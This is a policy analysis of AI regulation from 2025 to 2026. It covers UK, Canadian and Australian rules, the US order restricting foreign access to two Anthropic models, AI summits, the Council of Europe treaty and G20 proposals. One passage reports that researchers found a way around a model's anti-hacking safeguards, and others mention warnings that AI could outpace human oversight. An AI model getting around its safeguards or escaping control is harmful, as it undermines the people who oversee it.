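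In August the Trump administration warned that its tariff threat was "not a bluff", and the British government signalled that it was willing to reconsider its digital services tax. Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, calls this a concession. It was a limited one, because the government wanted to replace the tax with a global solution once one existed, not just scrap it, according to a Politico report that Kirkwood notes. Governments have been trying to agree on such a solution for years, so the tax could remain for a long time.

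In September a group of civil society organisations urged Burnham to keep the tax instead and extend it to AI companies, in a letter published by Tax Justice UK as *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). Washington has shown no sign of softening its position. In November the State Department said it also rejected any EU-wide digital tax, according to Kitson's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (2026).

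### A bill must wait for the world

Pressure for a British AI law grew in the autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a law much broader than the one Labour had first planned. The committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, wanted to:

- prohibit some uses of AI outright and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk
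- place duties on companies at every stage, from designing a model to using it
- create a single AI regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing

It found that existing British law mostly affects those who use AI rather than those who design it. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it. The AI Security Institute has no statutory power, so it depends on companies' cooperation, as it did before the 2024 election.

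The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has also proposed a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes ministers as unable to agree on how far alternative rules should go or which risks they should address.

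The government replied to the committee on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, that common international principles should come before a British law. He hopes to secure them through the G20 in a "Manchester Compact". A bill has no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

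Burnham clearly takes the danger seriously. According to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister read out a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) refers to a "dangerous tipping point" and mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services.

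He also said that people in the leading AI companies had told his government that intervention was needed. If so, a testing law should be less likely to drive those companies away than ministers feared in 2025. But a company can sincerely want global rules and still prefer to invest in a country without national rules.

Waiting for other countries makes sense for limits on training, which companies could escape by moving the work abroad. Like a minimum-participation clause, it would protect Britain from restraining itself alone. However, Burnham has not said how many countries must agree, or which ones, before Britain legislates, so the condition can postpone a bill indefinitely.

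The argument is much weaker when applied to the original bill. Britain can require companies that sell models there to submit them for testing whatever the G20 decides, and it already has an institute with the staff to test them. In September Burnham said that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). But while testing remains voluntary, each company decides whether the British government can examine its model.

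### Canada gives way in two days

Canada's digital tax took 3 percent of large online companies' revenue from Canadian users. The first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. Earlier that month François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, insisted that the tax would go ahead. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and two days later Champagne announced that Canada would rescind it so that the talks could restart.

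Evidence of coercion is rarely this clear. Canada's government wanted the tax, Trump made a threat, and the government changed its mind over a weekend and said why. Canada was also much more exposed than Britain, which helps to explain why Britain has kept its tax for longer. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while Britain sends about a sixth. The concession did not bring Canada lasting relief. Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods to 35 percent in August and broke off talks again in October, this time over a television advertisement.

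Canada's AI bill, by contrast, failed because of domestic politics. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in 2022, would have put duties on companies whose AI systems could seriously affect people. It lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and suspended Parliament, which automatically ended unfinished bills. Trump had not yet taken office. The bill's failure is therefore not evidence either way about whether Canada feared losing investment.

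The new government's decision not to revive the bill is more revealing. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and needed to make sure its economy benefited from AI. He also pointed out that neither the United States nor China wanted constraints, which is how a government reasons when it expects that others won't join it in restraint. But many Canadian experts and campaigners had criticised the bill as badly drafted, and ministers may also have dropped it for that reason.

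### Australia's abandoned guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, Australia's industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. They would also have applied to advanced general-purpose models. Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. In December the government published a National AI Plan that relied instead on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

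The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, had recommended in August that ministers pause the guardrails until they had checked existing laws for gaps. It thought AI could add more than A$100 billion to the economy over a decade and worried that unnecessary rules would slow its use. The concern is mainly that Australian businesses would adopt AI too slowly. Such rules would slow them even if every other country had the same ones, so an international agreement would not remove the concern.

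Australia also wanted foreign data centres, and Amazon had announced A$20 billion of investment in June 2025. The two concerns are hard to separate, since a minister who believes rules slow growth will usually also believe they deter investors. American pressure is a less convincing explanation. Eight days after publishing the plan, Australia began barring children under 16 from major social media platforms, most of them American. A government mainly trying to avoid a quarrel with Washington would be unlikely to do that.

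### Investment, tariffs or preference in London

Only one anonymous source says that investment fears delayed the British bill in 2025, but the government's behaviour supports the claim. Ministers were asking American companies to invest tens of billions of pounds and had made AI central to their plans for growth. They still wanted the institute to test models, so they had not changed their minds about the danger. The Guardian's sources described a rethink after Trump's election but no specific American threat against the bill.

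Fear of tariffs may have strengthened their reluctance, but it seems less likely to have been the main cause, because Starmer's government resisted much more explicit American pressure over other policies. According to Kirkwood, the government came close to cutting the digital tax in exchange for lower tariffs, but kept it. It also kept the Online Safety Act and Britain's food standards, even after Washington suspended the technology deal.

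Under Burnham the two motives are easier to tell apart. Tariffs explain the talks about the digital tax well, since the government became willing to reconsider the tax only after repeated threats, but they are a weaker explanation for the missing AI bill. Burnham may believe that only international rules will work, and his divided ministers may be unable to agree on a bill. He may also be avoiding another quarrel while Britain negotiates over tariffs. No minister has publicly blamed investment fears for the decision to wait, but the surviving investment pledges still give the government a reason not to put them at risk.

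The bill was also much easier to give up than the laws Washington had complained about, because the government had not published it and few voters would miss it. The digital tax raises money every year, and many parents and farmers would notice if ministers weakened online safety rules or food standards.

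## The American ban on foreign access to two AI models, June 2026

In early 2026 the Trump administration was still pressing its allies not to burden American AI companies with rules. But on 12 June it ordered one of those companies, Anthropic, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The United States, the leading state in AI, imposed this limit without any agreement among the allies to restrain the technology, and it lasted 18 days.

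### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model in April. It considered the model so good at finding software flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The EU negotiated for weeks and received an offer of access in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but it lost that access within days.

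The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.
- On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign access. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included.
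- On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June the department withdrew the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The list approved on 26 June contained more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing with the government which of them could have it. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the model only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, which the agency could not yet use. Washington evidently kept some influence over foreign access after the formal order ended.

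### A letter to one company

Most export controls are published rules that apply to every exporter. The Commerce Department can also send an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the department relied on. One, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

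The second power concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person, including a bank in London as well as a ministry in Moscow. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access for this reason. A commentator at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by threat, since it did not address American cybercriminals.

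The order's legal basis was doubtful. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring such access under export control, which suggests the department did not yet have the power to restrict it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

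The procedure was quick because few people had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve such letters, so the officials responsible for relations with allies had no formal say. By contrast, the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American atomic research in 1946, needed a vote in Congress.

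### The danger and the dispute

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) is based on a copy of the letter. The immediate cause of the ban was a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

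Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which competing models could also find. It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law. Anthropic later strengthened the safeguards and promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models.

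Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the June order was "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

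AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that officials may have wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5, and used export law because it was available. If so, they were not targeting allies in particular. This is plausible because ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that made government testing of new models voluntary and ruled out compulsory licences, so officials had no obvious domestic power to use.

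In another account, The Washington Post cited two White House officials who said that the administration had been considering controls for weeks, and that a telecommunications company from South Korea, an ally, had influenced the decision. Semafor had reported American concern that some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China. South Korea's three main operators all denied any connection, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Even if the Post's account is right, concern about one company doesn't explain why the order covered every foreigner.

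### What the allies asked for

In Ireland on 14 June, on his way to the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of the ban, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify.

The European Commission was more critical. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the security problem "a shared challenge" and said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

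The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for a British exemption, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The source was anonymous, but DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also reports that Washington rejected the request.

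South Korea's science ministry was still checking the facts on 15 June. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* reports that the ministry had obtained access to Mythos through a state internet-security agency, and that Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were members of Project Glasswing. The order applied to South Korea despite the country's importance as a supplier of memory chips.

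Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 June that Tokyo had not yet received a precise official explanation. She was less concerned about losing access than about the risk of attacks, which she feared Fable 5's three days on general release had already increased. If Washington was going to decide which information to share with whom, she wanted Japan treated "on a most-favored basis". Her remarks are in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

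President Macron, who was hosting the G7 in Evian from 15 to 17 June, looked for a way around the ban. Delegates discussed with Lutnick a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Macron argued that the ban would also hurt American sales, because nobody would buy a model that Washington could switch off overnight. He expected progress within weeks, Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Nine days later, Lutnick exempted the first organisations, all of them American.

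Britain, France and Japan all wanted better access. A trusted-partner scheme could have become a form of coordinated restraint if its members had agreed to withhold such models from the same outsiders, but the talks diplomats described were about who would be admitted. Japan's government seemed the most likely to accept a common limit, because its minister already thought the public release might have been dangerous.

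### Plans made before the ban

Many politicians said that the ban proved the need for sovereign AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries. But most of the best-known plans are older than the ban, and governments have announced much more money than anyone has clearly spent.

| | When | What it promises | Money |
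|---|---|---|---|
| EU technology sovereignty package | 3 June, nine days before the order | Triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, among other aims | A target of €422 billion over ten years, with no settled financing |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | Before the order | Support for British developers | £500 million fund |
| South Korea's foundation-model project | Before the order | A state-backed Korean model | No figure |
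| Japan's draft AI plan | 19 June, a week after the order | Less dependence on any one country or company | None specified for this aim |
| Mistral's funding round | Under discussion by 16 June, completed by 8 September | Research and computing power for its models | €3 billion raised |

The EU figures come from *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The €422 billion would have to come from both governments and private investors. The package is less strict about foreign suppliers than its name suggests, since only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. Cristina Caffarra, who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called it "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

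The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) from Japan's Cabinet Office calls for "AI Sovereignty" in government, defence and critical infrastructure. Although the plan came out soon after the ban, the ban is unlikely to have done more than sharpen some of its wording, because a national plan takes months to prepare. Canada published a strategy with similar aims the week before the order.

The ban seems to have had little effect on how much Mistral raised. Four days after the order, the company was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, or roughly €3 billion at €20 billion. Negotiations on that scale must have begun before 12 June. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its lawyers, Orrick (2026).

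The ban may have had more influence on who invested. Reuters reports that Samsung and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead Mistral's funding round, and that neither had invested in the company before. Samsung had lost access to Mythos in June. But investors had other reasons to be interested, since Mistral was already valued at €11.7 billion a year earlier.

Even Mistral's record round is small compared with what American AI companies spend. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic had agreed by May 2026 to pay a single competitor $1.25 billion a month to rent computing power. The round would cover less than three months of that contract.

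An AI Frontiers article cites the merger between Cohere, the leading Canadian developer of language models, and Germany's Aleph Alpha as an example of how middle powers can cooperate. The article appeared only a week after the order, so the ban can hardly have caused the merger.

### Satellites without American parts

The order is too recent to show whether allies will build substitutes for American models, but American export controls on satellites have a much longer record. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite made by the American company Space Systems/Loral. The company helped investigate the crash, and members of Congress feared that its advice would improve Chinese missiles. Congress then moved commercial satellites to the State Department's list of weapons, effective March 1999.

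Television satellites now fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting arms. Even sales to allies needed a licence, and so did the re-export of any European satellite that contained a single listed American part. This gave European manufacturers a strong reason to avoid American parts, and the company now called Thales Alenia Space began to sell satellites advertised as "ITAR-free". In July 2007 China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, on a Chinese rocket. The American rules were meant to keep satellite technology from China, but they had encouraged an ally to supply it.

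Independence was harder to achieve than Thales had thought. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled electronics without licences, including parts for these satellites. Thales then stopped offering the design. Sovereign AI projects that run on Nvidia chips also depend on American technology, although their dependence is widely known.

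Estimates of the American losses vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, put the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. A 2007 government survey of the space industry put lost sales at about $600 million a year between 2003 and 2006.

The market share figures are also hard to interpret. In one widely quoted comparison, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. In another, the American share of satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005, but that comparison starts four years before the rules changed. American output was also unusually high in the late 1990s, when companies were building large satellite networks such as Iridium. Only about 20 large commercial satellites were ordered worldwide in a typical year,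 so a few contracts could shift the shares considerably. European manufacturers would probably have gained market share even without the rule change.

The satellite export rules cost American companies some sales and led at least one ally to design around American technology. Congress allowed the government to relax them in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control the following year, after 15 years under the strict rules. An 18-day order gives allies much less reason to redesign anything, unless they expect another.

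American AI would also be harder to replace than American satellite parts were. European companies could already build complete satellites in 1999 and only had to find substitutes for certain parts. Europe has little AI computing power of its own, and Mistral's models lag behind the best American ones.

Kerry describes a less encouraging precedent for sovereign AI, although he means it as a warning to Washington. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. Europeans called for their own internet and data centres, and the distrust lasted for years. Yet the EU still relies on other countries for 70 percent of its cloud computing, according to Nolan. Anger at American control is not enough to create a competitor when the American product is better or cheaper.

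### More parties to a later agreement

If only American companies can build the most capable models, the American government can limit them by itself. A similar limit would need the consent of five governments if Britain, France, Japan and South Korea each had a comparable model. Each of those four countries would also have companies, skilled staff and perhaps a technological lead to protect. The controls on chip-making machines needed agreement from only three governments, and those three still disagree about older machines and servicing.

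A unilateral ban can therefore make later restraint harder, even if it was justified at the time. Allies have a good reason to want models that nobody else can switch off, and if they get them, more states could defect.

The ban also made one possible bargain harder, in which the leading state promises its partners a share of the benefits. In June the allies learned that their access could end within hours and that close military ties would not win them an exemption. They will probably now want any such promise written into a treaty, with a penalty for breaking it.

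Allies could limit the number of new parties by building an AI model together. AI Frontiers suggests the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that several European governments bought jointly, as a template for pooling money. A joint project would still create another frontier developer, but its members would have to negotiate a common position before dealing with Washington.

They could also turn to Chinese models that anyone can download. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that these would be an attractive back-up for some purposes (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). Using them would be much cheaper than building a competitor to Anthropic. But a limit agreed among the allies would then do little to control the models their own companies use.

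### How much one state can stop

The ban also supports a more hopeful view of restraint, because one government made two of the world's most capable models unavailable everywhere within hours, without a treaty, an inspector or a vote. If a model proved dangerous, that speed could matter more than the allies' irritation. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with government testing. Leicht doubts that the risk of losing customers will deter Washington, because no other country comes close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips.

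The government stopped the use of two products, and Chatham House points out that restricting a model around the time of its release does not slow the development of the next one. The order could have slowed Anthropic's research if it had lasted, since foreign employees do much of the work. But the second letter, on 26 June, restored those employees' access to Mythos 5 four days before the department lifted the rest of the order. Officials apparently did not want to hold back American development.

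Other models also remained available. The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considered comparable to Fable 5. The US government also could not have recalled Chinese models that people had already downloaded, because a government can switch off a model that runs on a company's own servers but not copies on computers all over the world.

The American power to halt access is strongest while the best models are American and customers use them over the internet. Using that power encourages customers to look for models that the United States cannot cut off. A government that expects to need this power in an emergency therefore has a reason to use it rarely and to consult its allies first.

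## AI summits, a treaty and the G20: what allies would sign, 2023 to 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two AI models off the market within hours with a single letter. By then governments had held four AI summits and negotiated a treaty, but none of the resulting agreements gave anyone a similar power.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Strongest promise | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
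| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments, for companies to follow | Companies test their models, publish the limits and deal with incidents | Voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Governments work together to identify risks | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Not to build or release a model whose risks they cannot keep below a threshold | Voluntary |
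| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | The United States, Britain, the EU and others | States make AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify, once five have done so |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States or Britain | Cooperation on open, inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | Cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | None |

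Signing most of these texts cost a government nothing, so the refusals tell us more than the signatures.

### Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China and the main American allies agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They imposed no obligations and accepted that each government would write its own policies, which might differ. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

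Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, also announced Britain's AI Safety Institute at the summit. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea came from a 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told Sunak that the pace of development had surprised even them.

Two days before the summit, the G7 had published the Hiroshima code, a list of eleven actions for companies that develop advanced AI, including outside testing, better security and public reports on what a model can and cannot do safely. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the code also covers tests for models that could copy themselves. He quotes Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, who said that its drafters "built heavily upon" promises that American companies had already made to the White House.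 The code therefore added little to those promises, which made it easy for Washington to accept.

Companies made the most restrictive promise of the period, and no government has matched it. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below it. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. Mistral had lobbied against binding duties in the EU's AI Act only months before it signed, and evidently found an unenforceable promise easier to accept.

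The companies were supposed to publish their safety policies before the next summit, in Paris. By March 2025, 12 of the now 20 signatories had done so, but Mistral had not. Governments had said in Seoul that they would work on common risk thresholds in time for Paris, but they did not produce any there.

### The treaty and its optional clause

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU, negotiated the one binding treaty on AI. Several non-members took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan. States that join must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to complain when a system harms their rights. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they think are incompatible with those rights.

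These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state may either apply the treaty's duties or declare that it will deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures". The second option doesn't exempt companies completely, but it lets each government decide what is enough. States can also leave out activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It excludes most research on systems not yet in use, so it would hardly apply to the training of a frontier model.

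The choice was a compromise. The United States sought exemptions for private companies, as Kraus notes, and at one stage proposed leaving them out unless a government decided to include them. Britain, Canada and Japan reportedly supported the Americans. The European Commission resisted because the EU was about to impose binding rules on its own companies and wanted others to face similar rules.

The Biden administration was collecting safety promises from the same companies at the time, so it is hard to attribute the American position to indifference about the danger. American law was probably a large part of the reason, since Congress had passed no general AI law and a treaty that regulated companies directly would have needed one. Sunak had likewise said that Britain would not rush to regulate. But American AI companies would also have wanted the exemption, and the administration did not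 have to say which reason mattered more.

The United States, Britain, the EU, Norway and Israel were among those that signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024. France and Germany do not appear separately because the EU signed for its member states. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Switzerland and Ukraine later that year. A state must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it, and at the end of 2025 the treaty still had too few ratifications to take effect.

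The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. This minimum-participation clause is weak. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino have signed, and those five could bring the treaty into force without any country that builds frontier models. The clause would not reassure a government that was afraid of restraining its companies alone. The treaty also has no court or penalties, and its members will only report to one another on what they have done.

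### Two refusals in Paris

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" that Britain had used. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the event as a signal of commitment to accelerating AI. French officials had started planning the summit well before President Trump's election, so the change was not simply a response to him.

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that restrictions would paralyse "one of the most promising technologies" in generations. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and criticised the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms. But he did want international rules that would help companies create AI.

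China, India, Canada, Japan and the other signatories of the summit's closing statement wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. They also wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and limit AI's environmental impact. Nothing in the statement would have slowed a company down, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

Washington gave essentially the same reasons as Vance, who opposed heavy regulation and what he called ideological bias in AI. The statement's wording probably also put the administration off. Kraus reports that the administration's later AI plan called for removing diversity, misinformation and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, and suggests that the administration may distrust all talk of AI risk because some of it touches on such subjects.

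The British government gave almost the opposite reason. It said it agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity" about global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. This was fair, since the text said much less about catastrophic risks than the Bletchley Declaration had. Downing Street said it was not aware of the American reasons.

But Britain's explanation fits its later behaviour badly. A year later it endorsed the Delhi declaration, which was no stronger on security, and this time the United States had endorsed it too. One Labour MP told The Guardian after Paris that Britain had little choice but to be "downstream of the US", and that American companies might stop working with the British institute if Britain seemed too restrictive. If ministers agreed, they feared losing access to American models, which is closer to pressure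 from a stronger ally than to fear of losing investment.

Investment was nevertheless a large part of the summit. President Macron had gathered roughly €110 billion for France, and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. About €150 billion of the Commission's total was to come from businesses and investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative, the coalition that asked five months later for a delay to the AI Act. A host raising this much money has an obvious reason to keep talk of limits out of the closing statement. Yet the investors made their pledges when the AI Act was already law and its duties for general-purpose models were six months away. The pledges show that having strict rules for models did not keep the money away, but they cannot show that investors were comfortable with those rules, because much of the French money was for data centres, which the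 Act barely affects.

### From Paris to Delhi

The G7 moved in the same direction. According to Kraus, its leaders' 2025 statement on AI, issued in Canada, never uses the word "safety", and the main dangers it mentions are strain on power grids and the exclusion of some people from the benefits. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* argued that the members were neglecting problems none of them could handle alone, such as the theft of a model's parameters or attacks on data centres. Work on either would have protected their companies, so even a government that cared only about competitiveness had reason to cooperate on them.

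At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. His government then endorsed the closing declaration, presumably because the declaration listed voluntary initiatives, which it did not regard as governance. Companies at the summit also committed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. Both commitments are useful, but they restrain companies less than the promise companies made in Seoul to stop work on a model if it became too dangerous.

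### The American position at the G20

In 2026 the United States chaired the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia. On 1 September it opened a series of meetings on AI in North Carolina by asking members not to create new bodies to oversee the technology. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, thinks the request was effective because it concerned procedure. Washington did not have to defend rules of its own, and without new institutions nobody would be in a position to write any.

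Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The G20 cannot compel its members, but national governments cite its wording when they act at home, so an agreed sentence against oversight could discourage regulators for years.

One of the hosts was Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had written to Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users. His government plainly accepts some limits on AI. A March 2026 Chatham House report argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international constraints on its companies when it can regulate them itself. Lutnick's letter is an example of the United States doing so.

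Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. The same month he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 leaders do not meet in Miami until 14 December, so it is not yet settled whether the American request will stand.

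Washington has been more flexible with China. Axios reported in September that the two countries would open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump, after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement. Biden and Xi had earlier reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons.

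An American official who fears losing a lead would see good sense in a deal that restrains China, the only serious competitor, rather than one that restrains Canada or France, which have few frontier models. But a deal with China leaves the allies to live with guardrails they had no part in negotiating.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after Miami. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had offered his country in September as an "honest broker" on AI because of its ties with America, the EU and China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he also planned to assure Trump that Britain's approach would be measured. On 30 November he proposed a Manchester Compact with four elements, which the Prime Minister's Office set out:

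- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Verification:** independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They were unsure how far it would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They added that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems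 (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The Compact does not yet bind anyone. Burnham told MPs that the four principles were "the start of a conversation". He wants leaders to sign a text at the G20 summit in Manchester. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait that long to act. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit. These will matter more than the principles if they are specific enough for an outsider to check.

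The G7, including the United States, had already accepted outside testing, incident reports and public disclosure in the Hiroshima code. The main change is the attempt to bring in China and the other G20 members. Burnham also went further on verification, suggesting that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. At the same hearing, the MP Liam Byrne reminded him how hard that could be, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had written about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

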